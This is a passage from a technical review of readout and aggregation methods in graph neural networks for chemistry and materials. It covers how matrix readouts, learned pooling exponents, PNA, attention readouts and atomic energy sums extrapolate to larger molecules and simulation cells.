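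Their argument against pooling begins with the range of the network. With four rounds of messages over 6 Å each, an atom's vector reflects surroundings up to 24 Å away. In a long enough chain, all rings far from the ends look the same and contribute the same amount $g_{\text{bulk}}$, so for $N$ rings a sum readout gives

$$P=N\,g_{\text{bulk}}+g_{\text{edge}},$$

where $g_{\text{edge}}$ is a constant for the two ends. This is a straight line, whatever the network has learned. A mean levels off instead.

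HARP avoids the limit by predicting a matrix that describes how a single electron moves through the molecule. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the orbital energies, and its eigenvectors are the orbitals, which can extend over the whole chain even though the network's contribution to each entry is local. A simplified formula shows where the fast growth comes from:

$$\alpha\approx\frac{4d^2}{\Delta},$$

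where $\alpha$ is the polarisability along the chain, $\Delta$ is the gap between HOMO and LUMO, and $d$ measures how far charge moves between the two orbitals. In HARP's predictions, $d$ grew roughly as $N^{0.68}$ and $\Delta$ shrank as $N^{-0.38}$, so the formula gives growth of about $N^{1.7}$. The full predicted polarisability along the chain grew as $N^{1.6}$.

The reference method, CCSD, is accurate but needs so much computation that it could only be run on chains of up to six rings (44 atoms). Up to that length, HARP's polarisability was within 1.3% of the reference. Its predictions for seven and eight rings continue the trend but have no reference values to check them against. HARP also predicted the lowest excitation energy, which falls with chain length and levels off. At five rings, its prediction was 0.12 eV below the reference calculation. Both the prediction and the reference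 were about 1 eV above measured values, and HARP's error came from its training labels.

For comparison, He and colleagues trained a network of the same type to predict the polarisability directly. Both kinds of model learn a correction to a calculation with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for electrons. B3LYP and BP86 are two versions of DFT, and BP86 overestimates the polarisability of these chains more and more as they get longer.

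| Readout | DFT version | Polarisability error | Error along the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix (HARP) | B3LYP | At most 1.3%, up to 6 rings | At most 2.3%, up to 6 rings |
| Matrix | BP86 | At most 4.3%, up to 5 rings | At most 5.8%, up to 5 rings |
| Direct | BP86 | 21% at 5 rings | 35% at 5 rings |

With the same DFT version, the matrix readout's error was at most about a fifth of the direct readout's, even though the matrix model trained on only about 10,000 molecules and the direct model on nearly all 41,000. The two networks differed slightly in angular resolution, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The range argument does not explain the direct readout's failure at five rings, because the chains exceed 24 Å only with six or more rings. The direct readout more likely failed there because its training set contained no molecules of that length.

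He and colleagues conclude that the architecture, rather than the training data, determines whether a property extrapolates. The DFT input also explains much of the extrapolation. HARP receives a DFT matrix for the same chain whose properties it predicts, so its starting point already includes orbitals that extend along that chain. For polarisability, it also receives information from a second DFT calculation, and without a learned correction it would return exactly the DFT polarisability. The growth with chain length is therefore largely present before the network applies any correction.

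The network's correction reduced the polarisability error on small test molecules from 1.57 to 0.12 atomic units. Since the direct model also started from a DFT result, the comparison shows that correcting the matrix works better than correcting the final number, but not how either readout would perform without DFT. The evidence also comes from a single family of flat, idealised chains. LEH-MACE is the harder test of a matrix readout because it receives only the types and positions of the atoms.

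### Larger molecules from predicted electron densities

Predicting a matrix can help even with the total energy, which a sum of atomic contributions usually approximates well. In *Physics-Aligned Electronic Ground-State Learning Improves Generalization*, Eberhard, Kainz and colleagues (2026) predict either the matrix that HARP corrects or the density matrix $P$, which describes where the electrons are. They then use the equations of DFT to compute the energy and other properties from the predicted matrix.

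A valid density matrix satisfies $P^2=P$ in a suitable basis, and its diagonal entries add up to the number of electron pairs. Eberhard and colleagues build these conditions into some of their models. The energy error is then proportional to the square of the error in $P$, so halving that error reduces the energy error to about a quarter.

In one test, models trained on molecules with at most 150 electrons were tested on molecules with up to 660. The two best models had mean energy errors of 0.21 and 0.56 millihartree (about 6 and 15 meV), 14 and 5 times lower than the error of the best conventional network trained on energies. Much of the improvement over earlier matrix models came from the training loss. Computing this loss in an orthonormal basis, in which the basis functions do not overlap, reduced errors in energies, forces, dipoles and densities by 87% to 99.5% on its own.

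As with HARP, part of the accuracy comes from a calculation on the target molecule itself. Each prediction requires one Fock build, the most compute-intensive step of a DFT calculation, though a full calculation normally repeats it many times. Conventional networks trained on forces still predicted them better than the best of these models.

### The cost of stronger structure

LEH-MACE was slightly worse than the soft minimum on molecules like those in its training set, with an error 0.01 eV higher on random molecules. Its error was also higher on unfamiliar molecular frameworks (0.207 eV against 0.189 eV) and on distorted geometries from simulated excited-state motion (0.326 eV against 0.279 eV). With 10,000 training molecules or fewer, LEH-MACE was the most accurate model even on random molecules. The more flexible readouts overtook it only with more data, as one would expect of a built-in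 prior. A prior does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary tests, since the orbital-weighted average had lower errors than the mean on those too.

Taking eigenvalues can also magnify a model's errors. In 4 of 87,396 test predictions, LEH-MACE produced couplings of 20 to 32 eV, which pushed S₁ far below zero, in one case to −71 eV. Most of the affected molecules were highly strained cages. Limiting the size of the matrix entries made such failures less extreme but did not eliminate them. Eigenvalues also take a lot of computation for large systems. Chen and colleagues note that the computation these models need does not scale linearly with the number of atoms, whereas that of their weighted average does.

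The benefit of a prior also depends on whether its assumption fits the molecules. In *Orbital-weighted learning for transition metal complexes*, Klassen and von Rudorff (2026) weight the description of each atom by its fraction of the orbital, which they get from a fast approximate calculation. A regression model then predicts the orbital energies from the weighted descriptions. In metal complexes with 73 atoms on average, the HOMO and LUMO are usually concentrated around the metal. For two standard descriptions, training on 128 complexes with weighting gave better HOMO predictions than training on 3,414 without it.

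Results were mixed on QM9, where molecules have 18 atoms on average and the orbitals often extend over most of the molecule. With atom vectors from the pretrained network MACE-OFF, weighting doubled the errors for the HOMO and the gap. With another description, FCHL19, it reduced the HOMO error by 8% and the gap error by 19%. Localisation probably doesn't explain all of the gain on the metal complexes. The complexes have different electric charges, which most of the descriptions leave out. Charge affects the orbital fractions, so the weights also gave the model information about charge.

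## Benchmarks of learned and combined aggregation

Designing the orbital-weighted average or the excitation matrix requires knowing the physics of one particular property. A flexible aggregation that can be trained to suit any property would be more convenient. But a model can learn the right aggregation only if the training data contain enough information to identify it, and data in which all inputs have the same size do not.

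### What inputs of one size leave open

Suppose a network aggregates with

$$A_q=\frac{1}{n^q}\sum_{i=1}^n h_i$$

and multiplies the result by a weight $w$. With $q=0$ this is a sum and with $q=1$ a mean. If every training set has $N$ elements, the prediction depends on $w$ and $q$ only through $wN^{-q}$. For any $q$, the weight $w=cN^q$ therefore gives the same prediction, $c\sum_i h_i$. For a set of $n$ elements, however, that network predicts

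$$c\left(\frac Nn\right)^q\sum_i h_i.$$

With $N=20$, the sum's prediction for a set of 100 elements is 5 times the mean's, and the prediction with $q=0.5$ is 2.2 times the mean's. As in the mutual information test by Levin and colleagues, these networks cannot be ranked using data of the training size. Making $q$ learnable does not help, because the value gradient descent reaches depends on where $q$ started and on the learning rates, not on how the target grows.

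Training on sets of different sizes supplies the missing information, but only with limited precision. Suppose the learned $q$ is off by 0.05 and $w$ makes the predictions correct for sets of 25 elements. The predictions are then off by about 1% for sets of 20 or 30 elements, 7% for 100 and 20% for 1,000. A network trained on sets of 20 to 30 elements therefore has to fit them very accurately to learn an exponent that still works for 1,000.

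The calculation also assumes that nothing after the aggregation can correct for size. An MLP after the aggregation can compensate for a wrong exponent within the training range, as happened when the mean network predicted the weights of short alkanes. Holding out the largest inputs for validation is more likely to reveal the error.

### Learning the exponents

Ko, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation*, let a network learn both $q$ and a second exponent, $p$. Their aggregation, GNP, computes for each coordinate

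$$\mathrm{GNP}(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\frac{1}{n^q}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n|v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For the values 1 and 3, some choices of the exponents give:

| $p$ | $q$ | Result | Equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Sum |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Mean |
| 10 | 0 | 3.00 | Almost the maximum |
| −10 | 0 | 1.00 | Almost the minimum |
| −1 | 0 | 0.75 | None of the four |

The formula is undefined at $p=0$, so training cannot move smoothly from a positive exponent to a negative one. GNP therefore uses a positive $p$ for half of the coordinates and a negative $p$ for the other half, and a linear layer mixes the results. GNP also needed a higher learning rate for $p$ than for $q$, because changes in $q$ affect the output much more, and with equal rates the network could settle on a poor $p$.

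They trained and validated on random graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs of 50 to 100. The baselines included all 16 combinations of sum, mean, maximum or minimum for aggregating neighbours and for the readout. They also included three more complex methods, which were set2set, SortPool, which keeps the highest-ranked nodes, and SAGPool, which removes nodes in stages. The table shows the average percentage error on the larger graphs, where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$.

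| Target | GNP | Best of the 16 | Best complex method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum degree | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1/n$ | 1.2 | 101.0 | 100.0 |
| $1/\sum_v(1/d_v)$ | 1.1 | 73.0 | 26.9 |

GNP was the only method that worked on all three targets. But a GNP readout with $p=-1$ and $q=0$ computes the last two exactly, so the test favours GNP as clearly as the star graphs favoured the mean. The experiment shows that training can find the right exponents when the family contains them. Ko and colleagues' theorem for the last target does not show this, because its proof sets the exponents to the correct values in advance.

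Learning the exponents made the results worse when a fixed aggregation already matched the target. For maximum degree on ladder graphs, Ko and colleagues report an error of 30.7% with GNP and 0.1% with a sum over neighbours and a maximum readout. For shortest paths in larger graphs with longer edges, the mean absolute error was 0.33 with GNP and 0.14 with min aggregation. GNP did beat the mismatched aggregations, whose errors ranged from 0.76 to 1.32, so it is a sensible option when the form of the target is unknown.

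The same networks were also accurate on protein graphs averaging 284 nodes, about ten times the training size, with errors of 1.7% to 3.4% on the three targets. On small molecules averaging 30 nodes, the error for maximum degree was 22.4%. These molecules are close to the training graphs in size but have far fewer edges, so the change in structure raised the error more here than the change in size.

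### What varied training data add

Training graphs with uniform structure can fail to determine the right aggregation, just as training graphs of uniform size can. In a 4-regular graph, the mean, harmonic mean, minimum and maximum of the degrees are all 4, so a network trained only on such graphs cannot learn which of them the target depends on. When Ko and colleagues trained GNP this way on $1/\sum_v(1/d_v)$, the error was 1.5% on larger 4-regular graphs, 80% on random graphs and 165% on trees. After training on random graphs with edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the error was at most 2.5% on every type of graph except trees, where it was 14.7%.

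Testing on only one kind of graph can hide an aggregation's weakness. On larger random graphs of the kind used in training, a version of GNP without negative exponents had an error of 2.1% on this target, compared with 1.1% for the full GNP. On another kind of random graph, with a few very well-connected nodes, the errors were 31.5% and 2.5%.

Ko and colleagues also trained on sets of 20 to 39 numbers and tested on sets of 50 to 99. The numbers came from normal distributions, and the targets were standard Bayesian estimates. The table below gives percentage errors on the larger sets. The Set Transformer uses attention throughout, so each element's vector becomes a learned weighted average of information from all elements.

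| Target | GNP | Mean | Sum | Set Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the distribution | 1.5 | 1.9 | 135.0 | 1.9 |
| Variance of that estimate, $1/(n+1)$ | 0.7 | 134.2 | 390.7 | 25.0 |
| Variance of the distribution | 3.1 | 107.1 | 369.1 | 40.8 |

On the first target, training brought both exponents close to 1, which makes GNP a mean. Set sizes between 20 and 39 therefore varied enough for training to identify the right aggregation. The sum network's failure is weaker evidence about the effect of varied sizes, because that network had only a linear layer after the sum and could not have learned to divide by $n$.

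The Set Transformer did well on the target that does not depend on the count and much worse on the one that depends only on the count. Like attentive aggregation, it gives the same output when every element is duplicated. It may have estimated the count indirectly, for example from the more extreme values in larger samples. The result on the last target is the most encouraging for GNP, because no choice of exponents reproduces that target's formula exactly.

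Most of these gains disappear on ordinary benchmarks. When Ko and colleagues put GNP into two existing networks for classifying proteins and molecules, accuracy on random splits rose by only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Several aggregations side by side

A network can also compute several fixed aggregations and learn how to weight them. Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, take the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum over a node's neighbours. They multiply each result by three factors that depend on the number of neighbours $d$:

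$$S(d,\alpha)=\Big(\frac{\log(d+1)}{\delta}\Big)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0,\,1,\,-1,$$

where $\delta$ is the average of $\log(d+1)$ over the training nodes. The four aggregations and three factors give twelve vectors, which a learned layer reduces to one. The method is known as PNA.

The theoretical case for PNA is that one aggregation is not enough when features vary continuously. A sum can preserve every neighbour through the digit code only if the possible features can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Corso and colleagues prove that distinguishing all multisets of $n$ real numbers takes at least $n$ continuous aggregations. For instance, {0, 1, 3, 4} and {0, 2, 2, 4} have the same sum, mean, maximum and minimum, but different standard deviations.

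For an atom with four bonds, PNA's four aggregations are enough to recover the neighbours' values in each coordinate. The minimum and maximum give two of the values, and the mean and standard deviation then determine the other two. For nodes with more neighbours, four aggregations cannot preserve all the values.

The factor with $\alpha=1$ replaces the sum, which is the mean multiplied by $d$. Going from 3 to 15 neighbours multiplies $d$ by 5 but $\log(d+1)$ by only 2. Corso and colleagues chose the logarithm because a factor of $d$ in every layer makes values grow exponentially with the number of layers. However, to count neighbours, a later layer must then undo the logarithm, which an MLP cannot do reliably beyond the degrees in its training data.

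"Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets" compares PNA with single-aggregation networks on standard benchmarks. ZINC is a set of molecules, each with a number to predict. CIFAR10 contains images, here converted to graphs in which every node has eight edges. The networks in the table do not use edge features and have similar numbers of parameters.

| Neighbour aggregation | ZINC, mean absolute error | CIFAR10, accuracy |
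| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.381 | 65.4% |
| Maximum | 0.468 | 69.7% |
| PNA without degree factors | 0.413 | 70.5% |
| PNA | 0.320 | 70.2% |

Sum aggregation beat max aggregation on molecules but lost to it on images, while PNA did well on both. The degree factors accounted for PNA's advantage over the sum on ZINC but made no clear difference on CIFAR10. Corso and colleagues explain that the factors are redundant when every node has the same degree.

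The problem of fixed size recurs here. If every training node has eight neighbours, $\delta=\log 9$ and all three factors equal 1, so the twelve vectors are just four vectors, each repeated three times. If the network gives the copies weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the training data determine only the total $a+b+c$. At a node with 80 neighbours, however, the factors are 1, 2 and ½, and the combined weight is $a+2b+c/2$. Such data therefore cannot determine how a network offered several aggregations should choose among them.

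The benchmarks above used test data from the same range as the training data. In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues trained on graphs of 15 to 25 nodes, validated on 25 to 30 and tested on up to 50. The six tasks included shortest paths, the diameter of the graph and whether it is connected. PNA had the lowest error at every size, and the maximum tended to be the best single aggregation. But all the networks got worse as the graphs grew, relative to always predicting the training average, and the values inside some of them exploded. The networks also ran more rounds of message passing on larger graphs, which added to the difficulty, so the experiment does not isolate aggregation.

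### Attention and neural readouts

The most flexible option is to replace the readout with a neural network. Buterez, Janet and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Readouts*, tested several on more than 40 datasets. One was a Set Transformer. Another applied an MLP to a single long list of all the node vectors:

$$\hat h=\mathrm{MLP}\big([h_1,h_2,\dots,h_M]\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of nodes in the largest graph of the dataset, and zeros fill the empty places in smaller graphs. The result depends on the order of the atoms, which the researchers accept because chemistry software can list them in a standard order. A third design, Janossy pooling, averages the MLP's output over several random orders, and others read the nodes one at a time with a recurrent network.

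The main comparison used five types of message passing and random splits. The best neural readout beat the best of sum, mean and maximum in 36 of 45 combinations of dataset and message passing for numerical targets, and in 93 of 147 for classification. This comparison somewhat favours the neural readouts, because it takes the best of five of them but the best of only three standard ones. But Buterez and colleagues did not tune the neural readouts' settings, and tuning might have improved their results.

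These results are for graphs of sizes seen in training. The MLP readout cannot process a graph with more than $M$ nodes because its first layer has no weights for the extra nodes. Setting $M$ higher would add input positions, but they would contain only zeros during training, so their weights would get no gradient from the data. Those weights would stay at their random starting values, and the additional atoms in a larger molecule would add noise. If training penalises large weights, the unused weights would instead shrink to zero, and the additional atoms would contribute nothing.

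On datasets of millions of compounds from the drug company AstraZeneca, the plain MLP was the only readout that gave a significant improvement. So a benchmark with random splits can favour the readout least able to handle larger inputs.

Set Transformer readouts accept graphs of any size. Researchers later added them to SchNet and DimeNet++ and reduced the errors for most quantum-chemical properties, including total energies, in tests that again used random splits. The poor results on $1/(n+1)$ are a reason to doubt that totals would also improve for larger molecules.

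Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine readouts in *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*, using 16 yes-or-no properties, such as whether every node has an edge to itself. For each property, they generated graphs of a base size and graphs with one to ten more nodes. Most readouts worked well on the larger graphs, and attention-based ones were among the best, but no readout was best for every property.

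This is good evidence for attention where the answer does not grow with the graph, but it does not carry over to totals, and the graphs had at most 30 nodes. The readouts had more trouble with pairs of graphs that differ in only one or two edges. With a mean readout, these pairs can get harder to tell apart as graphs grow, because a single deviating node counts for less. Readouts that also use products of node features (second-order pooling) detected such small differences better.

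### Keeping information that a sum discards

A sum can also lose information through cancellation. If the nodes of a six-membered ring have the values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, their sum is 0, the same as if all six were 0. Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026), in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, prove that every readout that is linear in the node vectors and ignores their order loses such differences. An MLP applied to each node before the sum could preserve this difference, for example by taking absolute values, so the proof does not rule out all sum readouts.

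Their alternative uses the symmetries of each graph to split the matrix of node vectors $M$ into channels, $M_\alpha=P_\alpha M$, where each $P_\alpha$ is a projection. It then records the magnitude of each channel, for example

$$\lVert M_\alpha\rVert_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j,k}(M_\alpha)_{jk}^2}.$$

In the ring, the alternating pattern falls into a channel of its own with magnitude $\sqrt6\approx2.4$, whereas six zeros give 0.

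When all nodes had the same features, this readout reached 90% accuracy on a benchmark of graph pairs that are hard to tell apart, while standard readouts did no better than guessing. Results on molecules were mixed. The MolHIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Readout | ZINC, error (lower is better) | MolHIV, score (higher is better) |
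| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.382 | 0.712 |
| Symmetry channels | 0.612 | 0.776 |
| Both | 0.399 | 0.792 |

Talhi and colleagues conclude that the new readout complements the sum but cannot replace it. They suggest that local chemistry determines the ZINC target, while overall structure matters more for MolHIV. Neither test separates molecules by size. The magnitudes are also an awkward fit for larger inputs, because duplicating all node vectors multiplies their overall magnitude by $\sqrt2$, whereas a total would double and an average would stay the same.

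A more flexible readout did not reliably help in metals either. Liao, Wakeda and Ohmura (2026), in *Charge density-supervised real-space representations for atomistic energy prediction*, trained networks on iron carbides that contain one hydrogen atom. The networks predicted the hydrogen segregation energy, which measures how much more stable hydrogen is at a site in the carbide than in pure iron and does not grow with the size of the simulated cell. The baseline summed one number per atom. Citing Schweidtmann and colleagues' advice to match the readout to the property, they added an MLP that takes this sum and the mean of the atom vectors as input.

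The change improved some predictions and worsened others on structures unlike those in training, such as iron with missing atoms or a boundary between crystal grains. This is only weak evidence against matching the readout to the target, because the new readout still feeds a sum into an MLP, and a change in cell size can therefore cause the same problem as in X-MACE. Most test structures also had atomic arrangements very different from those in the training data, which no readout can correct.

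### Rules that depend on the choice of datasets

If learning the aggregation is unreliable, a rule based on measurable features of the graph might do better. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, looked for such a rule on 24 node-classification datasets. They trained versions of GIN that differ only in whether they take the sum, mean or maximum over neighbours.

One candidate was label informativeness, which measures how much a neighbour's class reveals about a node's own class. On 16 datasets where training was stable, its rank correlation with the accuracy gap between sum and mean was 0.885, and a simple threshold picked the better of the two for 88% of held-out datasets. Over all 24 datasets, the correlation was only 0.51.

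The difference came from four Facebook friendship networks. Their label informativeness is close to zero, so under the rule a mean should work better, but a sum was 7% to 10% more accurate. Tests on the older datasets alone would not have revealed this failure. The large number of friends per person does not seem to explain the sum's advantage, because the advantage did not appear on artificial graphs that Sharma and Sharma generated with equally high degrees. The Facebook networks differ from other datasets with low informativeness in a statistic that reflects how well connected the whole graph is, but Sharma and Sharma do not have a formula that predicts the better aggregation for every graph.

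PNA did not remove the need to choose an aggregation. On three citation networks of scientific papers, it was 9% to 16% less accurate than the best GIN with a single aggregation. The standard splits of these datasets provide few labelled papers for training, so PNA may have overfitted because it has more weights to learn. If so, Schweidtmann and colleagues' objection that learned readouts need more data because they are more flexible would also apply to combined neighbour aggregation.

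## Experience with atomic energy sums in simulations of matter

The most widely used built-in sum is the one in machine-learned interatomic potentials. An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms, and hence the forces on them, as a function of their positions. Molecular dynamics simulations use these forces to move the atoms in many small steps. DFT can also supply the forces, but the computation it requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. According to *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), this often restricts routine simulations to hundreds of atoms and tens of picoseconds. A learned potential avoids this restriction if it can train on DFT results for small systems and then run on large ones, so extrapolation in size is its main purpose.

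### One network for every atom

Earlier neural networks for potential energies took the coordinates of all atoms as one list. Swapping two identical atoms could change the predicted energy, and a network trained for one number of atoms had no weights for any other. Behler and Parrinello (2007), in *Generalized Neural-Network Representation of High-Dimensional Potential-Energy Surfaces*, solved both problems by writing the total energy as a sum over atoms:

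$$E=\sum_i \varepsilon(G_i).$$

Here $G_i$ is a list of numbers that describes the surroundings of atom $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small neural network with the same weights for every atom. (With several elements, each element has its own network.) One type of entry in $G_i$ is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\eta(R_{ij}-R_s)^2}f_c(R_{ij}),\qquad f_c(R)=\tfrac12\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\pi R}{R_c}\Big)+1\Big]\ \text{for } R\le R_c,$$

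where $R_{ij}$ is the distance between two atoms, and $\eta$ and $R_s$ determine which distances count most. The function $f_c$ falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff $R_c$, which was 6 Å, and stays at zero beyond it. An atom that crosses the cutoff therefore causes no jump in the energy.

This model sums twice, first over each atom's neighbours and then over all atoms. As in molecules, only the second sum has more terms in a larger system. In a perfect silicon crystal, an atom has 46 neighbours within 6 Å whether the simulation contains 64 atoms or a million. As long as an atom's surroundings resemble those in the training data, $\varepsilon$ only has to interpolate.

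Behler and Parrinello trained a neural network on 8,200 DFT energies of silicon in 64-atom cells. On 800 other structures, its error was 5 to 6 meV per atom. The network was about 100,000 times faster than DFT at this size, and its computing time grows only linearly with the number of atoms. Their tests on molten and disordered silicon also used 64 atoms, so they did not measure the error on larger systems. They did not expect the network to work for small silicon clusters, whose structures differ greatly from the training data. They also noted that it leaves out interactions beyond its cutoff distance.

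Researchers have since used potentials of this kind to simulate very large systems. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation of 100 million atoms, which they describe as a milestone in computation, and another of the same size with Allegro, a more recent local network, on 128 graphics processors. Neither simulation establishes accuracy at that size, because running DFT on 100 million atoms for comparison is not feasible.

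Errors at different sizes are also hard to compare, because the error per atom can fall as systems grow even if the model describes them no better. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) evaluated a carbon potential on structures of different sizes and found that the error in the total energy rises with the number of atoms $N$, while the error per atom falls. This is expected if the errors of individual atoms are partly independent. Fully independent errors add up to a total proportional to $\sqrt N$, so the error per atom shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. An error of 5 meV per atom at 64 atoms would then become 0.5 meV at 6,400. If every atom had the same error, the error per atom would stay at 5 meV.

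### Measured errors on larger cells

Simulations of solids usually repeat a small cell of atoms endlessly in all directions. A supercell combines several copies of the crystal's basic cell, which leaves room for a defect such as a missing atom. In *Small-supercell and Small-dataset Training Strategy of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Dai, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Allegro on cells of fewer than 100 atoms and tested it on larger ones. They found the most stable arrangement of the atoms once with DFT and once with Allegro, then compared the total energies.

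For silicon dioxide with a missing oxygen atom and no net charge, the error on a 323-atom test cell fell from 0.184 eV after training on 17-atom defect cells to 0.023 eV after training on cells of 17, 35 and 71 atoms. The larger training set contained only 199 structures. For a copper atom in place of zinc in Cu₂ZnSnS₄, adding 32-atom cells to the 16-atom training cells reduced the error on a 128-atom cell from 0.230 to 0.010 eV. For a missing nitrogen atom in gallium nitride, however, the error on a 255-atom cell rose as the researchers added more small cells to the training data, though it stayed below 0.3 eV.

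The smallest cell was probably not enough because training on it alone gives a model no examples of the surroundings of an isolated defect. The 17-atom cell of silicon dioxide is only 4.91 Å wide in one direction, so the missing atom and its nearest copy are closer together than the 6 Å cutoff. In the 323-atom cell, they are more than 14 Å apart.

Charged defects were harder because their DFT energies include electrostatic interactions between the defect and its periodic copies, which depend on the size of the cell. A local model can fit this contribution as if it came from the surrounding atoms, and then predict the wrong value for cells of a different size. Training on one small cell size produced severe errors on larger cells. Training on several small sizes reduced these errors considerably, but highly charged defects still required larger cells in the training set.

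*Efficient Modelling of Anharmonicity and Quantum Effects in PdCuH2* (2024) gives an even clearer example of why training data matters. A potential trained on the single unit cell of this crystal had errors of up to 200 meV per atom on a 3×3×3 supercell. The same kind of potential trained on a 2×2×2 supercell had errors below 3 meV per atom at every size tested. In a simulation of one unit cell, all copies of an atom move in step, so the training data never include neighbouring copies moving in different directions, as they do in larger cells.

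Even a small box of liquid contains varied molecular surroundings. *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods* (2022) trained a potential on boxes of 16 water molecules and used it to simulate 64. The results agreed closely with a direct DFT simulation of the same size. Direct simulations with 32 molecules or fewer distort even simple properties, such as the typical distances between molecules. The small boxes were therefore adequate as training data even though they were too small for a realistic simulation.

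### What the total leaves open

*Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that only the total energy has a rigorous physical definition, and that a network can divide it among the atoms in many ways. If all training data are boxes of water, raising the energy of every oxygen atom by 2 eV and lowering that of every hydrogen atom by 1 eV leaves every total unchanged, because each molecule has two hydrogens and one oxygen. The change also has no effect on the total for a larger box of water, but it raises the predicted energy of a hydrogen peroxide molecule (H₂O₂) by 2 eV.

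A sum can therefore extrapolate well to larger systems and still fail on a new composition. Training data with varied compositions would determine the difference between the elements' energies. *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials* (2024) found that, among networks trained only on total energies, those whose atomic energies were closer to a quantum-mechanical definition also transferred better to unseen systems.

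### Size extensivity and size consistency

A model is size-extensive if its prediction for $k$ non-interacting copies of a system is $k$ times its prediction for one. It is size-consistent if its predicted energies satisfy $E(A\text{ and }B)=E(A)+E(B)$ for any two non-interacting systems $A$ and $B$, even different ones.

A sum of one number per atom meets both conditions for any network weights, provided that each number depends only on the atom's surroundings within a cutoff distance. When two systems are farther apart than the cutoff, each atom has the same surroundings as it would if its system were alone, so the total for the pair equals the sum of their separate totals.

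A sum of vectors followed by an MLP, as in EGNN, does not generally meet either condition, because the output need not grow in proportion to the sum $s$. An MLP $F$ with ReLU activations and no bias terms does satisfy $F(ks)=kF(s)$, so that model is size-extensive. It can still be inconsistent. Suppose that $F$ returns the larger of two numbers, which such an MLP can do exactly:

| System | Sum vector | Prediction | Correct energy |
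| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| B | (1, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Two copies of A | (6, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | (4, 4) | 4 | 6 |

A test that only duplicates systems would miss this error. Testing mixtures of different molecules would reveal it.

### Two distant ions

Two ions with charges of +1 and −1 attract each other with an energy of $-14.4/R$ eV at a distance of $R$ Å. A local sum with a 6 Å cutoff cannot represent this attraction beyond 6 Å, because neither ion has a neighbor within the cutoff and the predicted energy is therefore constant. If the training pairs are spread evenly between 7 and 20 Å, the constant prediction with the lowest squared error is −1.16 eV.

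| Distance | True energy (eV) | Local sum (eV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 Å | −2.06 | −1.16 |
| 10 Å | −1.44 | −1.16 |
| 20 Å | −0.72 | −1.16 |
| Infinite | 0 | −1.16 |

The model also predicts no force between the ions, although the true attraction at 10 Å is 0.144 eV/Å. It is still size-extensive, and for two such pairs far from each other it predicts an energy of −2.32 eV, exactly twice what it predicts for one pair.

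Two recent reviews differ on whether to call such a model size-consistent. Wu and colleagues do, because the model's energy for two non-interacting parts is exactly the sum of its energies for each part. They treat the missing attraction as a separate problem of physical completeness. Grasselli, Rossi and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-range electrostatics in atomistic machine learning* that local models are size-extensive but cannot generally guarantee size consistency when interactions reach beyond the cutoff. The example fits both descriptions, because the predicted energy of the separated pair equals the sum of the predictions for single ions but is 1.16 eV below the true energy of two isolated ions.

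More rounds of message passing extend a network's range only where there are atoms to relay the messages, so two ions separated by an empty gap wider than the cutoff still never exchange information. Grasselli and colleagues report that PhysNet, a message-passing network, needed explicit long-range terms to reproduce the correct energies of the separated fragments in reactions between methyl halides and halide ions.

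### Descriptors of the whole structure

If locality causes the problem, one might describe the whole structure at once. An early example is the Coulomb matrix, which has one row and one column per atom:

$$M_{ii}=0.5\,Z_i^{2.4},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{Z_iZ_j}{|R_i-R_j|}\quad(i\ne j),$$

where $Z_i$ is the nuclear charge and $R_i$ the position of atom $i$. The model takes the eigenvalues of the matrix as input and predicts the energy by kernel regression, in which a molecule's prediction depends on its similarity to the training molecules.

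The matrix contains every distance, but the regression does not add up contributions from separate parts. Two molecules far apart produce a longer list of eigenvalues that may not resemble the list for either molecule alone. With a common type of kernel, the similarity to every training molecule then falls towards zero, and the prediction tends towards a fixed value instead of the sum of the two energies. Such models are generally neither size-extensive nor size-consistent, so Grasselli and colleagues consider them accurate mainly for molecules of similar sizes.

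Moussa (2012) raised this objection in *Comment on "Fast and Accurate Modeling of Molecular Atomization Energies"* soon after the method appeared, and also found that counting the bonds and adding a fitted energy for each was more accurate than the learned model. *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials* (2021) reports that most recent methods for molecules had by then switched to sums over atoms, and that these are more accurate and transfer better, at least for extensive properties.

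The nonlinear regression contributes to the failure as much as the descriptor does. Grasselli and colleagues mention that linear regression on some whole-structure descriptors can predict size-extensive atomisation energies if the model has learned how the energy scales with the number of atoms.

### Adding long-range interactions

Most remedies keep the atomic energies and add an electrostatic term:

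$$E=\sum_i\varepsilon_i+\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{q_iq_j}{R_{ij}},$$

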